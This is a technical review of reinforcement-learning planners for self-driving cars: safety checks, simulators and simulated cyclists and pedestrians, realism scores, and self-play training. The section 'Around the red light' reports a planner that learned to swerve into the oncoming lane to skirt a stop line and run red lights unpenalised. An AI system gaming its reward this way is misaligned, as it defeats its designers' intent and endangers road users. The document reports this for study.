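A planner that trains behind a check may never learn to drive safely without it. With masking, the planner never tries the forbidden actions, so it gets no evidence that they are dangerous. Replacement can mislead it more directly. If the planner proposes going and the check brakes instead, the planner receives the reward for braking. It then learns that proposing to go is as good as proposing to brake, so training doesn't teach it to brake on its own.

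A penalty for each override removes that tie. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding this penalty cut failures to give way from 4.5 to 2.6 percent and time-outs from 3.6 to 1.4 percent. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides on the simulated drone, whether the check used replacement or projection.

Fewer overrides mean that the planner needs the check less often, but they don't show how it would drive without one. Neither of the 2022 intersection studies tested a trained planner with its check switched off. That test would be easy to run in simulation. It would be most informative if it compared the planner with one trained without a check, because that planner's training would have included the consequences of its own mistakes.

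A planner's reliance on the check does little harm while the check's assumptions hold. But the check and the planner usually work from the same list of positions and speeds, so if a cyclist is missing from that list, the check may approve an action that leads to a collision. A planner that had learned to approach blind corners slowly might still avoid the cyclist, but one that had learned to rely on the check would have no reason to slow down.

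## Simulated traffic and how its road users behave

Researchers have tested most of these planners and checks only in simulated traffic, so the results depend on how the simulated road users behave. If every simulated cyclist stops for the car, a planner can learn to drive straight at cyclists, and a test with the same cyclists won't reveal the fault.

### What a simulator supplies

During training, a simulator takes the planner's throttle and steering at each step, moves the ego vehicle and other road users, and returns the next state with its reward and cost. It resets the scene after a crash. Testing adds a fixed set of scenes and a scoring rule. The test is closed-loop because the planner's actions change the situations it meets next. For example, the test shows what happens after the planner starts a turn half a metre too wide, which a comparison with a recording would not.

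*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator that renders city streets in enough detail to supply simulated cameras and other sensors. Users can also read exact positions and labels directly from the simulator (*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Lian and colleagues trained their planner on this data instead of camera images. Because rendering images takes time, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) considers CARLA less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning.

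Other simulators start from recordings of real driving and give the planner a list of objects instead of images. nuPlan uses 1,282 hours of driving. *Waymax* (2023) lets users give any object its own behaviour model.

GPUDrive and PufferDrive reduce the scene to moving boxes and road lines, and run very fast. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared them with Nocturne, an earlier simulator of the same kind, on one graphics card.

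| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time until cars reach 80 percent of their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | About 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | About 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | About 4 minutes |

At PufferDrive's rate, the four million steps that Lian and colleagues used for training would take about 13 seconds. Distelzweig and colleagues put PufferDrive's step rate at roughly 9,000 times nuPlan's, but their PufferDrive-based benchmark was only 15 times faster than nuPlan when they ran the same rule-based planner on a single processor core. A 15-second scene took 27 seconds in nuPlan and 1.8 seconds in the benchmark. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from simulating many scenes at once.

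The fast simulators leave out much of what makes a junction hard to drive through. PufferDrive 2.0 has no traffic lights, and Distelzweig and colleagues list it as lacking pedestrians and cyclists. GPUDrive, PufferDrive and nuPlan also show the planner everyone in the scene, even a person hidden behind a parked van, whereas Waymax can hide objects that are blocked from view.

### Four ways to move a cyclist

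Suppose a cyclist slows at a junction, stops for a second and then crosses in front of the ego vehicle. A simulator can generate this behaviour with a script, a recording, a traffic formula or a learned model, and the planner learns something different from each.

Lian and colleagues use a scripted cyclist that picks a behaviour at random as the ego vehicle approaches. As they describe it, the cyclist is no more likely to go if the vehicle slows down and no less likely if it speeds up.

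A script can also react. Varga, Yang and Hohmann, in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Mixed Urban Traffic Scenarios*, set a pedestrian's next speed with

$$v_{\text{next}}=\frac{v_{\text{usual}}}{1+e^{\,c-\Delta t}}$$

Δt is the pedestrian's lead, or how many seconds before the car they would reach the crossing point. The constant c describes how cautious they are. With c = 2, a pedestrian with a 4-second lead walks at 88 percent of their usual speed, one with a 2-second lead at 50 percent, and one with no lead at 12 percent. If the car brakes, the lead grows and the pedestrian speeds up. The model is easy to inspect, but Varga and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and nobody in it misjudges the car or pretends to yield.

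In log replay, a simulated cyclist repeats a recorded movement whatever the ego vehicle does. If the recorded driver stopped to let the cyclist through, the replayed cyclist sets off at the same moment even if the ego vehicle is still coming. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes road users look far more aggressive than they are, because they never depart from their recorded route.

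Replay can also cause the opposite error. If the recorded driver went first, the replayed cyclist still waits, even if the planner has already stopped its car 20 metres back. A planner trained on this scene learns that yielding to a hesitant cyclist only wastes time.

**The Intelligent Driver Model.** The IDM is a formula for a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance. Its acceleration is

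$$a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in the time headway T and an extra margin for closing in. The maximum acceleration is a, and the comfortable braking is b. Distelzweig and colleagues use v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and δ = 4.

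With these settings, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind another at the same speed, has a desired gap of 16 metres. The three terms come to 1 − 0.20 − 0.64, so the car accelerates gently at 0.16 m/s². If the car ahead has slowed to 6 m/s, the desired gap grows to 27.5 metres and the follower brakes at 1.1 m/s². When both cars travel at a steady 10 m/s, the gap settles at about 18 metres. In ordinary IDM traffic, a car therefore can't tailgate the ego vehicle at one metre, and the ego vehicle will rarely be hit from behind when its planner brakes hard for a cyclist.

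The IDM formula responds only to whatever is ahead in the lane, so an IDM car does not react to a cyclist waiting at the kerb and brakes only once the cyclist is in its way. A cyclist moved by the same formula would speed up whenever the lane ahead was clear and would never hesitate. Montali and colleagues call IDM traffic overly accommodating, the opposite fault to that of replayed traffic.

**Learned models.** SMART, which won Waymo's 2024 realism contest, learned from traffic recordings much as a language model learns from text. Every half second, it picks a short movement for each road user from a fixed list, based on the map and everyone's movements so far.

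If such a model gives the standing cyclist a 30 percent chance of setting off in each half second, about a third of its simulated cyclists will still be waiting after 1.5 seconds. The chance can fall as the ego vehicle comes closer and rise as it slows, so the cyclist's response to the car can be based on data about people.

The model is least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely contain, such as someone sprinting across against a red light. Learned traffic also still crashes too often. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 8 percent on nuPlan scenes, compared with 24 percent for the next-best model, but this is still far above the rate for human traffic.

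### How real people respond to automated cars

There is little evidence on whether any of these simulated cyclists behaves like a real one facing a driverless car. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction*, found that most studies of pedestrians and automated cars use simulated data, driving simulators or virtual reality, and that recorded movements of real automated vehicles are scarce. A volunteer in a virtual reality headset cannot be hit by a car, and so may hesitate less before stepping out than at a real kerb. One team tested its speed controller in a real car on a test track, but the pedestrians were still emulated.

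Other researchers ask road users what they think of driverless vehicles. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, and *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) interviewed cyclists and recorded where they looked. Attitudes are a poor substitute for observed crossings, since a cyclist who distrusts driverless cars may still ride out in front of one.

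The eye-tracking study cites a paper whose title states its finding, "Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic". If people mostly read each other's movements, a cyclist will judge a driverless car by how early and how smoothly it slows. If simulated cyclists ignore the car's speed, a planner won't learn from their reactions to slow in a way that real cyclists can easily interpret.

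Each scene in Waymo's public recordings includes the company's own automated car, so the recordings give indirect evidence of how people behave around such cars on real streets. They do not show whether those people realised the car was automated. People may also change their behaviour as they get used to driverless cars, and a model trained on older recordings would not reflect that change.

### Scoring realism

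The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. An entrant receives a map and one second of recorded movement, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The evaluator uses these simulations to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that the evaluator can't compare two full sets of outcomes because each beginning has only one recorded continuation.

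Montali and colleagues do this separately for nine features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each feature, the evaluator sorts the simulated values into a histogram. It then finds the share q_t of simulated values that fall into the same bin as the recorded value at each time step t, and takes the geometric mean:

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\right)$$

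A weighted average over features and scenes gives the realism score.

Suppose the recorded cyclist stands for three seconds and then rides at a steady speed for five. If all 32 simulations copy this exactly, 37.5 percent of the speeds fall into the bin for standing and 62.5 percent into the bin for riding. Because the histogram pools all the time steps, even this perfect copy gets a speed score of only 0.375^0.375 × 0.625^0.625, or 0.52, and a simulated cyclist who rides for five seconds and then stands for three gets the same score. The measure can distinguish the two only if another feature, such as distance to the nearest object, differs between them.

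In Waymo's 2023 contest, an exact copy of the recordings scored 0.765 overall and the best entry scored 0.517. Waymo has since changed the features it scores and their weights, so scores from different years aren't comparable. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules. The leading models now score close to 0.786, and *AutoWorld* reports a similar score for its own model. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

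### Why likeness is not correctness

A high realism score shows that simulated traffic resembles the recordings, including their errors. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found a collision in 4.2 percent of the trajectories and a road departure in 16.3 percent. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored a copy of the human trajectories with every collision and road departure deleted. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

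The score also records only whether a collision happens in each simulated future. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 futures, the score of a perfect copy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single future hardly changed the score.

Harmless differences from recorded driving can also lower the score. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) shows a recorded car that turned into a car park and a simulated one that drove straight on without leaving the road. Both choices are sensible, but the simulated car scored low on map adherence.

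Simulated road users should sometimes crash. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers exist, and that a poor planner ought to have collisions with simulated traffic. Filtering out every simulated future that contains a crash may discard some crashes that were the ego vehicle's fault. Traffic used for testing needs a realistic rate of human error, but the recordings contain too few real crashes to provide one.

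Training simulated traffic to crash less often can make it behave less like human traffic, but this is not inevitable. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), one form of reinforcement learning cut a traffic model's collision rate from 12.4 to 7.5 percent, but its realism score fell from 0.724 to 0.703 as the model became more conservative. A second form, which penalised departures from the original model, cut the collision rate to 9.3 percent with a realism score of 0.728. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that the traffic model SMART had the highest realism in its comparison but collided more often than the self-play policies.

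Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to score than cars. Chang and colleagues trained simulated road users by self-play while keeping them close to a model of human movement. Their pedestrians and cyclists scored 0.729, and their vehicles scored 0.741. Without the human model, the scores were 0.648 for pedestrians and cyclists and 0.710 for vehicles. But the features used for scoring were designed for vehicles and don't cover whether a pedestrian keeps to the pavement or uses a crossing, so 0.729 is weak evidence that the simulated pedestrians and cyclists would behave properly at a junction.

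Simulated traffic for testing planners should, above all, rank good planners above bad ones. Chang and colleagues ran 38 planners in replayed traffic, in traffic from a leading learned model and in their own simulated traffic. Scores in their own traffic agreed less with the replay scores than scores in the learned model's traffic did. They interpret this as a sign that their traffic reacts more to the planner, but random behaviour would also reduce the agreement. Distinguishing between these explanations would require ranking the same planners on real roads.

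### One planner in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to measure how much a planner's score depends on the traffic around it. They started with Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes with IDM traffic. A rule-based planner called PDM scored 92 out of 100, a planner that imitates human drivers scored 83, and one trained by self-play scored 67. PDM can't change lanes, and it assumes that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction for four seconds. It generates 15 IDM trajectories with different target speeds, checks them for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. Following the lane and checking for collisions is therefore nearly enough to solve Val14, so a high score there is poor evidence that a planner can negotiate with other road users.

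The interactive test contains the 1,000 scenes in Waymo's recordings that ranked as hardest, based mainly on how many paths crossed the ego vehicle's, how often time-to-collision fell below three seconds, how sharply the recorded driver reacted to others and how crowded the scene was. Unless a failure sets an episode's score to zero, half the score depends on following the lane's direction, 30 percent on staying near its centre and 20 percent on comfort.

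Each planner drove these scenes in eight kinds of traffic, and the table shows six of them. The same network controls the cautious and aggressive cars. Distelzweig and colleagues trained it to drive in different styles.

| Planner | Self-play cars | IDM cars | SMART cars | Log replay | Aggressive cars | Cautious cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
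| PDM | 29.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| PDM with self-play | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

The self-play planner, which trained with copies of itself driving the other cars, scored 59 among self-play cars, 45 among IDM cars and 37 against log replay. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to its training partners. The scores alone don't prove this, because self-play cars may just be easier to drive among. Every planner in the table did better among them than among IDM cars. Switching from self-play to IDM cars lowered the self-play planner's score by 24 percent, but it also lowered PDM's by 18 percent and the plain IDM planner's by 27 percent, and neither of those planners was trained.

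Collision rates are better evidence of overfitting. The self-play planner's at-fault collision rate was 0.5 percent in self-play traffic, 4 percent in IDM traffic and 21 percent in log replay. PDM's rate stayed between 0.9 and 3.1 percent in the same three kinds of traffic. Some of the 21 percent probably comes from replayed cars being unable to brake, but IDM cars can brake, so this doesn't explain the planner's higher rate in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic. That gap persisted through 100 billion steps of self-play training.

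PDM avoids collisions partly by making little progress. Among IDM cars, it reached its goal in 25 percent of the interactive scenes, against 80 percent for the self-play planner. The hybrid in the bottom row uses PDM until all 15 of PDM's trajectories score zero, then simulates each of the self-play planner's eight most likely actions for one second and chooses the best. The hybrid came first in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. Among cautious cars, it trailed the self-play planner by one point, well within the spread between training runs. Against log replay, it still caused a collision in 11.5 percent of scenes.

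Distelzweig and colleagues also measured how realistic their traffic was. Self-play cars scored 0.64, IDM cars 0.67 and SMART cars 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the recordings. The self-play planner did best in self-play traffic, which was the least realistic of the four.

BehaviorBench varies only how the cars behave, while pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in all eight kinds of traffic. A cyclist who hesitated for the original car hesitates for just as long whether the ego vehicle stops, creeps or speeds up. No cyclist gives way to the ego vehicle or accepts its offer to wait, so the results don't show how any of these planners would negotiate with people outside cars.

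### What perfect information leaves out

Most simulators supply exact positions and speeds, but a real car has to estimate them from sensor data, and the estimates can be missing, wrong or late.

If the planner acts on data delayed by 0.3 seconds, a cyclist who has just set off still appears stationary, and a car at 10 m/s has moved 3 metres in the meantime. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes that simulators often assume fixed computing times, while on a real vehicle the delay varies from cycle to cycle. In racing, the worst delay often matters more than the average, and the same is probably true when a cyclist sets off without warning.

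A late or missing detection can also affect every later stage of processing. *ADPerf* (2025) traced one such failure in a driving system that had begun to drop sensor frames. When the system failed to detect an obstacle for more than a second, its tracking module treated the obstacle as gone. When the obstacle next appeared in a frame, the system treated it as new, with no past positions, and so predicted its path badly. Because the predictions didn't match the observations, the system replanned frequently, which took so much computing time that the car froze.

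The car in that case had a conventional planner, not a learned one, and it stopped and hit no one. But the same loss of history would be serious with a hesitant cyclist. A planner with memory can use the fact that the cyclist was moving a second ago, but if the tracker starts afresh, the cyclist appears to have been standing still all along.

Simulated traffic largely leaves out people who are hidden from the car's view. In Waymo's traffic simulation challenge, entrants simulate only the road users that the recording car had detected by the end of the first second. Someone still undetected at that point can't walk out from behind a van later, so a traffic model can score well without ever producing the situation where slowing down early helps a planner most.

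Rendered sensors reintroduce some of these errors but add others. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same camera-based planner in scenes that differed only in how the simulator drew the other cars, and the safety results changed. A collision in such a test may be due to a badly drawn car rather than the planner.

Adding errors to the exact positions in a fast simulator takes less computation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument from work on automatic emergency braking that photorealism may be unnecessary if the simulated errors are distributed like real ones. That condition is demanding because real misses come in runs, as when low sun or a parked van affects one frame after another. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses a cyclist in 5 percent of frames. If the simulator made each miss independent,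 ten in a row would occur about once in ten trillion tries, and the failure in *ADPerf* would almost never appear in training. The planner would learn to ignore brief misses and be unprepared for a cyclist who goes undetected for a whole second.

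## Learning by self-play among cars, cyclists and pedestrians

In self-play, the other road users learn during training, whereas scripts, recordings and formulas fix their behavior beforehand. The policy that drives the ego vehicle, or other policies learning alongside it, also control the oncoming car and the cyclist, so the traffic improves as the planner does. Programs trained this way have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Road users instead have to agree on who goes first, and a planner that has learned to do this with copies of itself may still fail to do it with people.

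### Careful and reckless partners

If all the copies had the same reward, the planner would only meet drivers as careful as itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, gave each simulated road user its own reward weights, drawn at random for each episode. In their simulator, Gigaflow, an agent that collides at v metres per second receives

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,v)$$

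where α, its aversion to crashing, lies between 0 and 3. Reaching a goal earns 1 point.

Suppose an agent can either push in ahead of an oncoming car or wait ten seconds. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting lowers the value of a 1-point goal by about 0.03. A collision at 5 m/s subtracts 0.5 points for the most reckless agent (α = 0) and 3.5 points for the most careful (α = 3). Counting only these terms, the most reckless agent gains by pushing in whenever the collision risk is below about 7 percent, while the most careful gains only if it is below 1 percent.

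Other random weights determine how heavily an agent is penalized for running a red light, leaving the road or driving against the traffic. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but not the other agents' weights, so it can judge an oncoming driver only by how the car is moving. Up to 5 percent of agents are deliberately made to miss other vehicles some of the time, and up to 10 percent are made to brake sharply at random moments. A single network learns all the driving styles, so engineers can make it drive carefully after training by setting the weights.

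### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The stated cost is less than $5 per million kilometres, or at most about $8,000 for the full run. Some skills appear late in training. For example, when an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway, cars in the farthest lane merged unreliably after 10 billion training steps and reliably after 100 billion.

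Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of their scenes. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Best earlier planner | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based, with scripted surprises | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan Val14 | IDM | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | IDM on recorded paths | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

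Beating planners designed for each benchmark is impressive, but the results in the table have some limitations. Gigaflow's training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's own, so only the scenarios in CARLA were new. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the formula for the Waymax score themselves. Driving among the IDM traffic in nuPlan and Waymax also requires little negotiation.

The researchers also reviewed the collisions and blamed the planner for none of the 15 in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes and 5 of the 187 in Waymax's 44,097 scenes. Four of the nuPlan collisions involved pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into a car that had stopped or was trying to avoid them.

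In CARLA, pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road caused a fifth of the recorded infractions. The researchers argue that preventing these collisions would require "drastic overfitting" to the scenario, but a planner that slowed down wherever someone could step out might avoid some of them without knowing the scenario in advance.

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its cars travel more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and leaving the road. In that test, 50 copies of the policy shared each map, all with weights set for careful driving. The researchers switched off the random disturbances to the cars' movement and made each car treat itself as 10 centimetres larger on every side. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the test included no pedestrians or bicycles. The figure therefore measures how rarely careful copies of one policy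 hit each other or leave the road, which is useful for building a traffic simulator but not for estimating the danger to a cyclist.

### Pedestrians and cyclists that learn

Gigaflow's smallest agents in training take up as much space as a pedestrian but move by the same equations as a car. They start on the road and lose points for leaving it, so the training traffic includes no pedestrians who wait at the kerb and decide whether to cross. Under the listed settings, even these agents can reach at least 13 m/s (48 km/h).

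*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. All types share the network layers that interpret the scene, but each has its own memory, action outputs and value estimate.

| | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Acceleration and steering change gradually | Can turn on the spot and stop at once; up to 3 m/s | Steer like a bicycle; top speed 7 to 13 m/s |
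| Penalty for a collision | 2 to 4 points, plus a term for speed | 0.5 to 2 points | 1 to 3 points |
| Other rewards and penalties | Keeping to the lane, smooth driving | Penalties for walking in the road away from a crossing and for hurrying | Bonus for riding near the edge; penalty for speeding |
| Destinations | Along the lanes | Over a crossing or along the pavement | Along the lanes |

A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian, but hitting a cyclist is penalized the same as hitting another car. Pedestrians also receive a smaller penalty for a collision than cars do, although a real pedestrian would be hurt far more than a driver. This probably makes the simulated pedestrians bolder than real ones, which may be good practice for a planner.

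Chang and colleagues tested whether the car's planner improves when it trains among cyclists and pedestrians that are also learning. They compared it with a second planner trained among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. The test was InterPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes to add jaywalkers, road works, crashed cars and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The planner trained with all three types learning scored 67.5 on the official set of 80 scenes, compared with 54.2 for the second planner, and 70.1 on the full set of 335, compared with 66.7.

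Nearly all the gain comes from the 80 official scenes. If they are part of the 335 and the score is a plain average, the two planners scored about 70.6 and 71.0 on the other 255. Chang and colleagues say that difficult interactions with other road users are concentrated in the official scenes. That would explain the pattern, but it also means the evidence depends on a few dozen scenes and one reported score for each planner.

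Another planner from the same company, Applied Intuition, makes the result harder to interpret. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July, three months before SHRED. It describes a simulator that places learning cars on real street maps among scripted road users, including pedestrians at crossings, jaywalkers, parked and crashed vehicles, and cars driven by the IDM. Its planner controls only cars, yet it scored 70.9 on the 80 InterPlan scenes and 71.3 on all 335. SHRED's published comparison omits this planner, although SHRED was trained in the TerraZero simulator.

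A planner can therefore score high on InterPlan without training among pedestrians and cyclists that learn. Training with jaywalkers and road works seems to work as well, perhaps because InterPlan tests those same situations. The two planners also differ in network and training, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of pedestrian is better for training.

TerraZero also scored 94.2 on nuPlan Val14, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. Wu and colleagues trained TerraZero on maps from nuPlan's cities, which were not in Gigaflow's training data. That could explain such a small difference.

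### The argument that safe driving emerges

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues conclude that robust and natural driving can emerge without any human examples. Extending that conclusion to safety among people takes an argument along these lines:

1. Every road user loses reward in a collision, so all of them learn to avoid collisions.
2. Avoiding collisions reliably requires settling who goes first, so they arrive at something like traffic rules.
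3. Their partners range from careful to reckless, so they learn not to count on anyone else's good conduct.
4. With enough practice, these habits carry over to streets used by people.

The most detailed evidence against it comes from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia trained planners using a Gigaflow-style method on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use one in a real car. Each episode put 32 learning vehicles in a 200-metre square, with random reward weights and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The team then watched recordings of the failures and built test scenes to find out which traffic rules the planner had learned.

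### Around the red light

In the Tartu simulator, a car loses points if it crosses a stop line while the light is red. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the planner learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the line and run the red light without a penalty. This is reward hacking, where a policy earns the reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

The team found this manoeuvre in 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. Most of the others came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction.

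The Tartu team suggests an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car used. That should work, but someone has to notice the loophole first. A planner that practises for decades of simulated time has many chances to find such loopholes, and a person had to watch recordings to spot this one.

Gigaflow's planner hardly ever ran a red light on the same routes, and the Tartu team believes its reward was very similar. More training may help, since the planner in these tests had 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Its network was also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's.

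### Several conventions, one law

Training at a larger scale can't help where the reward doesn't favor one outcome over another. As an invented example, suppose a car turning left meets an oncoming car, and each can go or wait. The car that goes first earns 1 point and the one that goes second earns 0.9. If both wait, neither earns anything, and if they collide, each loses 10.

| | Oncoming car goes | Oncoming car waits |
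|---|---|---|
| Turning car goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0.9 |
| Turning car waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two conventions are stable because neither driver gains by departing from them alone: the turning car always waits, or the oncoming car always waits. Both avoid every collision and earn 1.9 points in total, so self-play can settle on either, but only the first is legal. A planner that learned the second would never collide with copies of itself, but it would turn across the path of human drivers who expected it to wait.

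The Tartu team observed something close to this in 63 scenes where a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the planner changed the yielding in only one scene. The reward had no term for stop lines, so the planner had no particular reason to use them. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that local priority rules follow from avoiding collisions.

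Planners trained by self-play can learn driving conventions when the map and the reward encode them. Wu and colleagues report that their planners learned, without any human examples, to drive on the left in places where traffic does so. The map gave the direction of each lane, and the reward penalised driving against it.

Pedestrians depend on conventions even more than drivers do. The Tartu planner stopped for the pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent of scenes, passed behind them in 71 percent and drove in front of them in 15 percent.

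Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision only if the pedestrian keeps walking. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, so the planner never encountered one who stepped back from an approaching car. SHRED's pedestrians can respond to a car, which ought to help, but Chang and colleagues give no comparable results for crossings. They also acknowledge that self-play may not produce the finer rules of priority.

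### Partners who make room

In self-play, the car that has to make room is usually driven by a copy of the policy that needs the room. The Tartu team lists relying too much on other vehicles' cooperation as one of its planners' faults. In CARLA, the planner sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved again, because the CARLA car had no rule for backing down and the planner did nothing to resolve the standoff. Three of the planner's 15 collisions with vehicles also happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane.

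Random reward weights are meant to prevent this reliance by including partners who won't make room. Judging by the Tartu training records, they only partly succeed. Collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, and 49 percent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1. If vehicles met at random, such pairs would make up about 19 percent of all pairs, so they were roughly four times as likely to collide as other pairs. The other driver's weight made little difference, so careful agents had evidently not learned to protect themselves from reckless ones much better than less careful agents had. The team attributes this to the limits on what one driver can do to avoid a collision, which is probably right at a junction where somebody ignores priority.

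The partners are also less varied than they appear, because all but the few defective agents run the same network and pursue some version of the same reward. A reckless Gigaflow driver takes risks because they tend to increase its reward, whereas a human driver who pulls out in front of a cyclist has more often failed to look, and may freeze or swerve on noticing the mistake. BehaviorBench found that a self-play planner caused more collisions among unfamiliar IDM cars than among cars driven by the same kind of planner, which is consistent with this weakness.

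Self-play may still be a good way to train a planner, because it gives far more practice in reacting to other road users' movements than recordings can. The argument's weakness is its assumption that a planner that learns to avoid collisions will also learn people's habits, since nothing in the simulation contains those habits.

### Half an hour of recorded driving

A small amount of recorded driving can supply some of them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network to imitate recorded drives, then froze it and used it as an anchor during self-play. The training objective adds a penalty for straying from the anchor:

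$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\tau\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here training minimises the loss. π is the policy, τ is the anchor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's in the situations the policy encounters.

Suppose the anchor waits for the oncoming car 90 percent of the time in the left turn. The penalty term is 1.76 for a policy that waits 10 percent of the time, 0.37 for one that waits half the time, and zero for one that also waits 90 percent of the time. Since both conventions earn the same reward, even a small λ favours the one in the recordings. A small λ also lets the policy depart from the anchor where imitation would cause a crash.

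The researchers tested the planners in 10,000 scenes where everyone else repeated recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each outcome.

| Recorded driving used | At-fault collision | Left the road | Reached the goal with no collision, on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
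| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Using thirty minutes of recordings reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data did not clearly reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also less severe, and the number in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from about 50 to 1. The best imitation model in the comparison learned from 52 days of driving and still caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes.

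With 30 minutes of data, however, the planner left the road more than twice as often (last column), so its overall success rate hardly changed. On a city street, a car that left the road would often end up on a pavement with people on it.

Part of the improvement may come from slower driving. The planner without recordings had no reward for comfort or for keeping to a speed limit, and it finished its episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 for the anchored planners. A slower car would probably hit fewer people whether or not it had learned their conventions. A self-play planner with a simple speed penalty would have been a useful comparison.

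In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored planners' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, although some of those collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

The same experiments also suggest that self-play, by training planners among partners who react, adds something that recordings lack. Planners trained against the recordings did best in that test, with at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but they collided in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of scenes when they met one another. Anchored self-play with at least 30 minutes of data kept such collisions to 0.2 percent of scenes or less.

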